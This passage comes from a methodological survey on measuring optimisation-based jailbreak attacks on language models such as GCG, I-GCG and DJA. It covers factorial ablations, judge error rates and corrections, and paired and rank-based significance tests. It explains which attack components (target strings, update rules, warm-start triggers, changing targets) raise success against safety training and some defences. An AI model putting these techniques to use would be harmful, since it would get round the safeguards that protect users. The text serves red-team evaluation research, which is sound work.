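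The usual ablation, which tests a few partial versions of an attack, can understate or overstate the effect of each change here. A tester who adds one change at a time to the old attack finds gains of 0 and 2 points and may discard both changes. A tester who removes one change at a time from the new attack finds that the success rate falls by 26 points without the new optimiser and by 28 without the new loss. Together these drops total 54 points, almost twice the new attack's improvement over the old one. Publishing results for all four combinations of optimiser and loss avoids the problem.

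### Three changes in I-GCG

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, present an attack called I-GCG, which changes three things in GCG. (The I-GCG in *Claudini* is apparently a different method.)

- The new target adds a clause to the affirmative opening in which the model describes its own answer as harmful.
- The new update rule can replace several tokens per step. It takes the seven best single-token changes, merges them one after another, and keeps the combination with the lowest loss.
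- The new start is a trigger from an earlier successful attack on an easy request, used in place of filler.

On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded 54% of the time and I-GCG 100%. I-GCG makes three changes to GCG, which gives eight possible combinations. The I-GCG paper's ablation covers five of them, and its other experiments cover two more.

| New target | New update rule | New start | Success | Average iterations |
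|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 54% | 510 |
| Yes | No | No | 82% | 955 |
| No | Yes | No | 72% | 418 |
| No | No | Yes | 68% | 180 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 82% | not given |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92% | not given |
| Yes | No | Yes | not given | not given |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 55 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the new target contributes more to success, while the update rule and the start contribute more to speed. The single changes in the table fit this, since the target adds 28 points to plain GCG and the start adds only 14. But the order reverses when components are removed from the complete attack. Success falls by 8 points without the target and by 18 without the start. The table doesn't include the complete attack without the update rule, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

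The update rule adds 18 points to GCG with the old target and nothing with the new one, an interaction of −18. Jia and colleagues also tested the rule with four shortlist sizes for the replacement tokens at each position, and it added between 18 and 26 points at every size. But the rates at the default size match the ablation rows with the old target, so these tests probably never paired the rule with the new target.

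The same overlap affects a comparison with an attack based on random search. Without their warm starts, I-GCG scored 82% and the random search scored 50%, which Jia and colleagues offer as evidence for their optimisation techniques. But GCG with the new target also scored 82%, so the new update rule may not have contributed to the lead. With warm starts, both attacks reached 100%, so their success rates can't show whether one still searches better.

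With 50 requests per cell, these interactions are only suggestive. If the cells are independent, the standard error on the −18 is about 12 points.

### Unequal budgets inside one ablation

The runs with only the new start and those with only the new target also had different iteration budgets. The published running times equal 50 requests times the average number of iterations times the seconds per iteration, so the averages must include failed runs. With only the new start, 16 requests failed and all 50 runs together took 9,000 iterations, so the failed runs could have had at most 562 iterations each, even if the successful ones had taken none. With only the new target, the average was 955 iterations, so some runs must have had at least that many. This agrees with the paper's description, which gives a limit of 500 iterations for warm-started runs and 1,000 for a timing experiment with plain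 GCG.

The choice of iteration limit could even reverse the conclusion about the new target. If the runs with that target had the 1,000-iteration limit of the timing experiment, the nine failures used 9,000 of the 47,750 total iterations. The 41 successes then averaged about 945 iterations, and at most four came within the first 500. Plain GCG's 27 successes averaged only about 93 iterations, and at least 23 came within the first 500. With a limit of 500 iterations, the new target alone would have scored at most 8% and GCG at least 46%, turning a 28-point gain into a loss of at least 38 points.

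The new start is also hard to separate from the other changes. I-GCG produces the starting trigger by running the complete method on an easy request, with the new target and the new update rule. If the ablation used that trigger to test the new start alone, the result already includes some benefit from the new target and update rule. The example triggers in the paper include fragments of the new target's wording. A cleaner test would start from a trigger that plain GCG found with the old target.

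Jia and colleagues also took starting triggers from a randomly chosen request and from a hard one. The complete attack's success rate was still 100%, but the average number of iterations rose from 55 with the easy request to 78 with the random one and 112 with the hard one. Starting from the easy request's trigger therefore speeds up the search. Any effect on the success rate would be hidden, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

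One experiment in the paper does test every combination of the new start and the new update rule, though on a different task. Jia and colleagues added them to a random search for prompts that get prohibited images past a filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Random search alone succeeded on 57% of 100 prompts. Adding the new start raised this to 79%, adding the update rule raised it to 75%, and adding both raised it to 83%. The main effects are 15 points for the start and 11 for the update rule, and the interaction is −14 points because each change adds much less when the other is already in place.

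On Llama-2 with the old target, the same two changes had an interaction of +6. Both figures could be due to chance, so they don't show that the pattern differs between the tasks.

### A changing target with two optimisers

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a crossed design. Its attack, DJA, extends the earlier *Dynamic Target Attack* and replaces the fixed target string with one that changes during the search. In each round, DJA samples at least 30 responses from the target model with the current trigger in place. A language-model judge scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The first 20 tokens of the best response become the target for up to ten optimisation steps before DJA samples again.

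DJA can carry out those steps with either of two optimisers. One searches over tokens as GCG does. The other follows COLD-Attack, an older method that adjusts continuous scores for every possible token and then converts them into text. Because both GCG and COLD-Attack also exist as separate attacks with fixed targets, the experiment has the outline of a two-by-two grid. These are the average success rates on Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B:

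| Optimiser | Fixed target | Changing target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG-style | 27.5% | not reported |
| COLD-style | 47.0% | 98.8% |

(The paper prints 25.5% for GCG, but its four results average 27.5%.)

Xiu and colleagues describe the GCG-style version of DJA in detail but give no success rate for it. If that rate is $x$, the interaction in percentage points is

$$(98.8 - 47.0) - (x - 27.5) = 79.3 - x$$

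One more set of runs would distinguish three cases. A rate of about 79% would mean that the changing target helps both optimisers equally. A rate of 40% would give an interaction of 39 points, and much of DJA's lead over GCG would depend on combining the changing target with the COLD-style optimiser. At 95%, the choice of optimiser would hardly matter with a changing target.

Filling the cell would still not isolate the changing target, because DJA differs from the fixed-target attacks in other ways:

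- DJA lengthens its trigger only when the search stalls, and its triggers averaged 3.16 tokens in this comparison. The other attacks always used 20.
- Every attack had 300 optimisation steps, but this limit leaves out the responses that DJA samples. A request that used all 30 rounds would need at least 900 of them.
- The judge that chooses DJA's targets also decides whether an attack succeeded, which favours DJA.

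The two versions of DJA may also differ in how success is measured. According to the appendix, the COLD-style version generates one response per round for evaluation, while the GCG-style version reuses its whole batch of sampled responses, which gives it at least 30 chances to succeed per round. However, the pseudocode for the GCG-style version shows a single response. A tester who ran the missing cell would have to choose one rule for both versions.

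An experiment with *Dynamic Target Attack* comes closer to testing the changing target alone. On Llama-3-8B, it kept the optimiser and the total of 200 steps fixed and varied how often the attack chose a new target. With one target for all 200 steps, the success rate was 34%. Ten targets raised it to 85%, and a new target at every step raised it to 100%.

The paper attributes the rise to fresh targets being closer to what the model is likely to write. But each new target required another 30 sampled responses, so the total ranged from 30 to 6,000. More rounds probably also gave the judge more finished responses to accept, as in the earlier best-of-K comparisons. To separate the two explanations, a tester could sample and judge just as often while keeping the original target.

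### What a grid costs

A GCG run took about an hour on Gemma-3-12B. At that rate, if every cell needs 45 runs, a two-by-two grid would take about 180 GPU-hours, and a grid of five optimisers and five losses would take about 1,125. Each additional model would add the same number of hours again. If an attack has several new parts, each one doubles the number of cells.

With the same number of runs, however, a grid measures average effects more precisely than a one-at-a-time test, and it also measures interactions. Suppose a tester has 400 runs to study three changes. Testing the old attack and each single change takes four cells of 100 runs, so each comparison is between 100 runs and 100 others. A full grid has eight cells of 50 runs, but each change is present in half of them, so the tester can estimate each main effect by comparing 200 runs with the other 200.

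If every cell in a two-by-two grid has the same chance variation, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, because a main effect is the average of two differences between cells and the interaction is one of those differences minus the other. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs. A test just large enough to detect a 10-point main effect will miss many 10-point interactions.

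A cheaper option is to run only a balanced selection of the cells. For three changes, four cells are enough if each change is present in two of them. I-GCG's ablation happens to contain such a set, consisting of the three single changes and the complete attack. From these four cells, the main effect of the new target is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(82 + 100) - (72 + 68)\big] = 21$$

The same calculation gives 11 points for the update rule and 7 for the start. But the saving means that the effect of each change can't be separated from the interaction between the other two, so the 21 points measure the effect of the target alone only if the update rule and the start don't interact.

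The remaining cells can test that assumption. If the effects added up, these estimates would put the attack's success rate at 79% without the new target and 93% without the new start. The reported rates were 92% and 82%. Chance and the unequal budgets may account for part of those errors, but a tester relying on the four cells would have overestimated the drop from removing the new target and underestimated the drop from removing the new start.

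When the grid is large, a tester can run every pairing on a few requests, then spend most of the budget on the pairings that matter to the claim. Screening the optimisers with only the old loss is risky because it would eliminate the new optimiser in attack B. Whatever the screening method, the final runs should include all four combinations of the old and new parts, on requests that were not used in the screening.

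### Cells that can't run

Some search algorithms cannot be used with some objectives, so a grid that crosses the two will have gaps. For example, GCG is incompatible with a judge's score, so crossing GCG and random search with the token-forcing loss and a judge's score gives only three usable cells. Three cells are not enough to calculate the interaction between algorithm and objective.

Averaging each objective's results over whichever optimisers were run with it can rank the objectives wrongly. Suppose random search succeeds on 20% of requests with the token-forcing loss and 30% with the judge's score, and GCG succeeds on 50% with the token-forcing loss. The token-forcing loss then averages 35% and the judge's score 30%, although the judge's score did better with random search, the only optimiser that could use both. Entering a zero for the missing pairing would make this worse, because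 it would count an attack that never ran as one that ran and failed.

The tester can compare only the optimisers and losses that work in every combination, and describe the other cells separately. They can also substitute a related loss that GCG can use, such as the REINFORCE objective, but that loss belongs in its own column of the grid.

### Other models and defences

An interaction measured on one model may not hold on another. In the experiments described in the previous section, Zhu and colleagues tested both GCG and AutoDAN with standard and selected target strings on two models. This table uses their GCG results with one selected opening.

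| Model | Gain from selected targets with GCG | Gain with AutoDAN | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.8 points | 72.7 points | +30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 points | 8.6 points | −19.6 |

The selected targets helped AutoDAN more than GCG on Llama-3, but helped GCG more on Llama-3.1. The direction of each difference stays the same if GCG uses four selected openings. With the standard target, AutoDAN already did far better on Llama-3.1 than on Llama-3, which left less room for improvement. The two methods also used triggers of very different lengths, so the grid crosses target strings with whole search set-ups rather than search algorithms alone. Even so, a tester who examined only one of these closely related models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method gained more on the other.

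A complete attack can also beat its baseline in one study and lose to it in another. Jia and colleagues report a success rate on Llama-3 of 100% for I-GCG, compared with 58% for GCG. Xiu and colleagues report 15% for I-GCG and 42% for GCG on Llama-3-8B, although I-GCG led by 28 to 62 points on the other three models. Their tests used a different judge and allowed 300 iterations, and I-GCG evaluated half as many candidates per step as GCG. The iteration limit is a plausible reason for the reversal because the new target slowed the search on Llama-2, but only a grid on Llama-3 could confirm this.

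Defences add another condition. Jia and colleagues tested GCG and I-GCG against three defences that change the prompt:

| Defence | GCG | I-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% |
| Demonstrations added to the prompt | 28% | 22% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 40% | 74% |
| Protective text found by optimisation | 6% | 18% |

I-GCG's lead ranges from −6 to 34 points. The ablation of its three changes used an undefended Llama-2, so it doesn't show which change got past the reminder, or whether one of them did harm against the demonstrations. Finding out would require testing the same combinations against each defence. The undefended model in this table would be a bad choice for such tests, because GCG already succeeds 98% of the time and any change could add at most two points. A model or defence against which GCG succeeds about half the time would leave room for both gains and losses.

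## Scoring the responses and testing the difference

Each cell in a grid of optimisers and losses contains a success rate calculated from a judge's verdicts. Two cells can differ because of the attacks, the judge's mistakes or chance. A tester has to deal with the judge's mistakes before running a significance test, because the test treats every verdict as correct.

### How judges reach a verdict

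Refusal-phrase matching, described in the first section, takes the least compute. It checks only for listed phrases, so it can count an evasive or irrelevant answer as a successful attack and a complete harmful answer that opens with an apology as a refusal.

Fine-tuned classifiers are language models trained to imitate human verdicts. The HarmBench classifier, based on Llama-2-13B, takes the request and the response and outputs yes or no. The StrongREJECT classifier, based on the much smaller Gemma 2B, outputs a score between 0 and 1, and testers often count a score above 0.5 as a success.

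A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, with written scoring instructions. The instructions define success, so GPT-4o judges in two papers may measure different things. With some instructions, the model checks whether a response breaks OpenAI's usage policy, while with others it rates how specific and convincing the response is.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human labels. They collected GPT-4o-mini's responses to 60 harmful requests, each rewritten by 11 jailbreak methods, and discarded responses that contained refusal phrases. They then labelled 330 responses by hand, counting a response as a success only if it completely answered the original request. The published percentages imply that 73 responses were successes.

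A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The paper reports the TPR as recall, and the FPR can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases, then the safety classifier Llama Guard | 0% | 0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 85% | 21% |
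| GPT-4o-mini with HarmBench's instructions | 81% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini with StrongREJECT's instructions | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with JailbreakRadar's instructions | 99% | 91% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 2% |

The judge in the first row detected no successes, but it still agreed with the human labels on 77.9% of responses because 77.9% of them were failures. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a judge works.

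JailMeter's lead warrants some caution because its designers also defined success and labelled the responses. Discarding the obvious refusals also made the test harder, so these judges would have lower false-positive rates on an ordinary mix of responses.

### The same judge can favour one attack

Using one judge for both attacks seems fair, but a judge can make more mistakes on one attack's responses than on the other's. Chouldechova and colleagues show the effect with a short derivation. Let $a$ be the true success rate of an attack that gets one response per request. A share $a$ of the responses are real successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, $1-a$, are failures, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. The expected measured rate is the sum:

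$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Suppose two attacks both have a true success rate of 0.40, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 for both. Its FPR is 0.05 on the first attack's responses and 0.20 on the second's. The expected rates are

$$0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.39$$

$$0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.48$$

The second attack appears nine percentage points better, although the two are equally effective. This false gap grows as the true success rate falls, because the judge has more failures to misclassify as successes. If both attacks truly succeeded on 10% of requests, the measured rates would be 13.5% and 27%, making the second attack seem twice as effective.

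If the judge had the same error rates on both attacks, the ranking would stay the same but the measured gap would shrink. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 for both, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models' responses and still have different error rates on them. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the responses from each model are real successes, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

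Real attacks produce different kinds of text that judges can misclassify. Triggers that look like gibberish can make a model produce text that sounds harmful but doesn't answer the request, and common judges often flag such text. In the study of Generation Exploitation, the judge flagged responses containing only special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

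*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) points out that each extra attempt gives an attack another chance of a false positive. If the judge has an FPR of 0.05 and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless responses to a request. An attack that gets ten attempts can therefore outscore one that gets a single attempt, even if neither ever succeeds.

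### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the equation for $a$ gives the correction:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the two attacks in the example, the formula gives $(0.39-0.05)/0.85 = 0.40$ and $(0.48-0.20)/0.70 = 0.40$, so the second attack's false lead disappears. The formula works only if the judge flags real successes more often than failures. It also requires error rates measured separately on each attack's responses, so a TPR published with the judge is unsuitable because it was measured on other responses.

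To estimate these rates, people have to label a random sample of each attack's responses, ideally without knowing which attack produced them. If they label $m$ responses per attack, the labels alone give the corrected rate a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{a\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m}}$$

With 100 labels per attack, the standard errors are about 3.0 points for the first attack and 5.2 for the second. The 95% margin on the difference is about 12 points, which is larger than the nine-point error the correction removes. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 550 labels per attack. These margins don't include the random variation in the measured success rates, which adds further uncertainty.

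A different calculation makes better use of the same labels. The tester divides the labelled responses by the judge's verdict and finds the share of real successes in each group:

$$\hat{a} = \text{ASR}\times(\text{share of flagged responses that succeed}) + (1-\text{ASR})\times(\text{share of unflagged responses that succeed})$$

For the second attack, 75% of the flagged responses and 7.7% of the unflagged ones are real successes, so the corrected rate is again $0.48 \times 0.75 + 0.52 \times 0.077 = 0.40$. This version avoids dividing by a small number, which would magnify errors. With 100 labels per attack, the margin of error from labeling is about 9 percentage points. With about 300, it falls to 5.

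Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a judge that fails badly, but in this example it is too few to tell whether a difference of a few points is real.

For best-of-$K$ success, the tester has to correct the judge's verdict on each request rather than each response. A request the judge counts as a success is a real success if any of its $K$ responses answers it, so checking one flagged response may not be enough.

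### How far judges disagree

Tan and colleagues scored the same GCG attacks with refusal phrases and with GPT-4o. On a small Llama model, the success rate was 68.7% with refusal phrases and 39.9% with GPT-4o, a gap almost as wide as the one on the Qwen model in the first section. Phrase matching was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning, because that reasoning rarely contains the standard refusals. The success rate on that model was 4.0% when scored with GPT-4o.

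The choice of judge also affected the ranking. Tan and colleagues tested a GCG variant that sometimes accepts a candidate with a higher loss. On the Llama model, the variant succeeded more often than GCG when responses were judged by refusal phrases (73.6% to 68.7%), but less often when GPT-4o judged them (37.8% to 39.9%). Both gaps are within the variation between repeated runs, so neither ranking is reliable, but someone who used only refusal phrases could have reported an improvement. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so its lower figures are not necessarily correct.

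Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT classifiers on a much larger scale. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models using 300 requests from the HarmBench dataset, and had both classifiers score 5,269,564 responses. An attack counted as successful if any prompt produced during the search worked. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates. A constant difference would be harmless, but this one varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model.

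Some runs failed to finish. The study also has no human labels, so it can't show which classifier is more accurate. But when two classifiers disagree about a response, at least one must be wrong, and if their disagreement varies by attack, the choice of classifier can change which attack scores highest.

A difference between models can stop being statistically significant when humans label the responses. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally safe. With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to 0.38. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated counts from a chart, but small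 errors in reading it would not explain such a large change.

### What people found in flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check with human labels. The experimenters used 100 HarmBench requests and four models, with five kinds of attack: the plain request sampled repeatedly, GCG, GCG with the REINFORCE loss, PAIR, and the character-altering attack Best-of-N. People labelled 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The labelling rules were fairly lenient, since a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. Even so, only 1,437 responses, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

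The experimenters then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses. For every pairing of model and attack, half the chosen responses were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, so testing a judge on one model's responses would not have been enough.

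A different score threshold would not have helped the judge JailJudge much. In the study's results for Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% for GCG with the REINFORCE loss. Random scoring would do this half the time.

The title overstates how badly judges perform in ordinary use. Every harmless response in the set was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged as harmful, so the set had none of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had not flagged, so its TPR and FPR can't be calculated from the study. The labels do show its precision, which is the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

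The paper multiplies each attack's success rate by this precision. In one case, Best-of-N falls from the highest success rate to the lowest. This is good evidence that false positives can determine a ranking, but the corrected rates themselves are uncertain. The calculation leaves out successes that StrongREJECT missed. It also treats each successful request as if it had one flagged response, although Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts. If a fifth of flagged responses are harmful and a request has five flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$, assuming independent errors. For this reason, the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request.

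Combining several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests, the judges in this study were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged.

Another option is to keep only requests on which judges do well. Keeping only the study's 41 easiest requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a caption. But the study chose these requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. The success rate would also cover only easily judged requests, and the attack that does best on those may not do best on the others.

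### When an attack optimises the judge's score

A search for high judge scores, such as GCG with the REINFORCE loss, can find harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags (see the section on losses). Suppose a judge flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. An attack that tries 300 harmless responses then has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the judge flags. If the same judge also does the final scoring, that response counts as a jailbreak.

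A second judge with an independent 1% error rate would reject 99% of these false successes. Real judges share some errors, so a second judge removes only part of the bias. If it makes the same error as the first judge on half of these responses, half of the false successes will remain. A comparison between this kind of attack and ordinary GCG therefore needs both a judge that neither attack used and human labels on a sample of responses from each attack.

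The same applies when an attack uses a judge only to choose among finished responses. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers trained the scoring model and the final judge the same way, on different data from the same source. The two models probably share many errors, so using separate models offers less protection than it seems to.

### Fixing the response length

Testers usually stop a response after a set number of tokens, and that number affects the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite HarmBench's finding that the measured success rate falls as the target model's responses get longer. They suggest that the judge's error rates may change with length. A short limit may also raise the measured success rate by cutting off the model's refusal when it follows an affirmative opening.

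If one attack's responses stop at 100 tokens and another's at 500, the first attack will get credit for openings that never lead to harmful content. Using the same limit for both prevents this, but a limit that is too short can still favour one attack. A response that tells a story first may need several hundred tokens to reach the harmful content, while a direct answer reaches it at once.

Beyer and colleagues note that some researchers fix the number of tokens the model generates and others fix the number the judge receives. They consider it most realistic to judge the whole response, up to where the model ends its turn. A tester who needs a limit can set it high enough for most responses to finish and report the share of responses it cuts off for each attack.

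An automated judge should also see the original request rather than the version altered by the attack, as the labellers did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This keeps the trigger from influencing the verdict directly.

### Paired outcomes on the same requests

Once both attacks have verdicts of comparable quality, the tester can ask whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose attack A succeeds on 52 of 100 requests and attack B on 45 of the same 100. Sorting the requests by both outcomes gives more information than the totals:

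| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 37 | 15 |
| A fails | 8 | 40 |

The 37 requests on which both attacks succeed and the 40 on which both fail can't help decide which attack is better. The evidence comes from the 23 discordant requests, on which only one attack succeeds. If the attacks were equally good, each discordant request would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8, in either direction, is

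$$p = 2\sum_{k=15}^{23}\binom{23}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 0.21$$

Under the exact McNemar test, two equally good attacks with 23 discordant requests would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The result is weak evidence that A is better, but it doesn't show that the attacks are equally good. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −2 to +16 points.

Treating the two sets of results as separate samples would give a wider interval, from about −7 to +21 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some requests are hard for both attacks, and comparing the attacks on the same request removes that variation. Beyer and colleagues had only the totals when they reanalysed the comparison of o1 and Claude, so they used unpaired tests. The p-values might have been different with outcomes for individual requests.

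If attack A really succeeds where B fails on 15% of requests, and B succeeds where A fails on 8%, a tester needs about 370 requests for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Beyer and colleagues report that common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests and that some studies use only 40 or 50. Many published comparisons are therefore too small to reliably detect a seven-point lead.

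Repeating each request with several random seeds requires a different calculation, because three seeds on 100 requests produce 300 pairs of outcomes but still cover only 100 requests. A tester can compute each attack's success rate on every request, subtract one from the other, and test the 100 differences, for example by randomly flipping their signs thousands of times and counting how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

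A significance test cannot detect a biased judge. In the earlier example, two equally good attacks had expected rates of 39% and 48% because the judge's false-positive rates for them were unequal. With 1,000 requests, this difference would be highly significant, and adding more requests would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Comparing many optimisers at once

A benchmark with 14 optimisers has 91 possible pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level could produce several significant differences even if all the optimisers were equally good. Ben-Tov and Sharif addressed this with a Friedman test followed by a Nemenyi test, both rank-based.

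The Friedman test uses the mean ranks of $k$ optimisers over $N$ tasks to check whether the optimisers differ at all. If they were all equally good, every mean rank would be close to $(k+1)/2$, which is 7.5 for 14 optimisers. The test adds up the squared distances from this value:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{R}_j$ is the mean rank of optimiser $j$. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, which has 180 tasks, the statistic was 1,468. It would be about 13 on average if the optimisers were equally good, and 2,340 if every task ranked them in the same order. The optimisers clearly differ, but the statistic does not identify which ones. A few very weak methods, such as HotFlip, could produce a large value even if the leaders were equally good.

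The Nemenyi test then provides a single threshold for all the pairs, called the critical difference. Two optimisers differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of optimisers, to allow for the larger number of pairs. For 14 optimisers at the 5% level it is 3.354, which reproduces the published threshold:

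$$3.354 \times \sqrt{\frac{14 \times 15}{6 \times 180}} \approx 1.48$$

The gap between PAL and GCG is just above the significance threshold. MAC ranks between them and doesn't differ significantly from either. The benchmark isn't precise enough to separate MAC from PAL or GCG, but that doesn't make MAC equal to both, since PAL and GCG differ from each other.

A tester who cares about only one pair of optimisers should choose it before the benchmark and compare the two directly, task by task. This avoids the Nemenyi threshold, which is strict because it covers all 91 pairs, and keeps the other 12 optimisers from affecting the result.

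### Which runs are independent

The formula for the critical difference assumes that the 180 tasks are independent, but they come from only four models and 15 requests, with three seeds for each combination. If PAL suits a request, it will probably do well on that request with all three seeds and perhaps on all four models. The 12 runs on that request would then provide less evidence than 12 independent tasks.

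Treating larger groups of runs as single units raises the threshold:

| Independent unit | Number of units | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 180 | 1.48 |
| Pair of model and request | 60 | 2.56 |
| Request | 15 | 5.12 |

The gap of about 1.5 between the mean ranks of PAL and GCG is well below the significance threshold for 60 units. But that gap comes from ranking individual runs, and a tester who uses 60 units would first average each optimiser's loss over the three seeds and then rank the averages. Averaging removes some of the luck in individual runs, so a slightly better optimiser would win more consistently, and the mean ranks could move further apart. PAL's lead over GCG might therefore still be significant, which someone could check using the runs that Ben-Tov and Sharif published.

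The right unit depends on the claim. For a claim about these 15 requests on these four models, the random seed is the only source of chance, and the tester can estimate its effect by rerunning the searches with new seeds. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the tester has to account for the choice of requests, for example by repeatedly drawing 15 requests at random from the original 15, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the ranks each time. A claim about language models in general would rest on only four models, two of them from the same family, and no statistical method can make up for so few.

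The similar ranking on the four embedding models supports the broad order more convincingly than a very small p-value does, because it doesn't depend on the number of runs. On those models, however, the gap between PAL and GCG was only 0.83, below the critical difference of 2.03.

### McPAL's first place

McPAL, which adds MAC's running average to PAL, came first in the jailbreak benchmark, 0.23 ranks ahead of PAL. With 15 optimisers instead of 14, the critical difference is 1.60, about seven times that lead. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore describe McPAL, PAL and MAC as statistically tied.

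McPAL also had the best mean rank on the embedding models, at 2.27, compared with 2.94 for PAL and 3.16 for MAC. The critical difference was 2.19, so this lead isn't significant either. Two first places are somewhat better evidence than one, but if the three optimisers were equally good and always took the top three places, McPAL would lead both independent benchmarks by chance about one time in nine.

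Ben-Tov and Sharif based McPAL on PAL and MAC after seeing both do well in the benchmark, then tested it under the same setup. Any luck that helped PAL and MAC on those requests could also help McPAL. Testing on new requests would remove this advantage.

For a lead of 0.23 ranks to be significant, each of the 15 optimisers would have to run on about 8,700 tasks, even if all the tasks were independent. Running only McPAL and PAL, on new requests and with the same starting triggers, would take much less compute and would still test whether the running average improves PAL.
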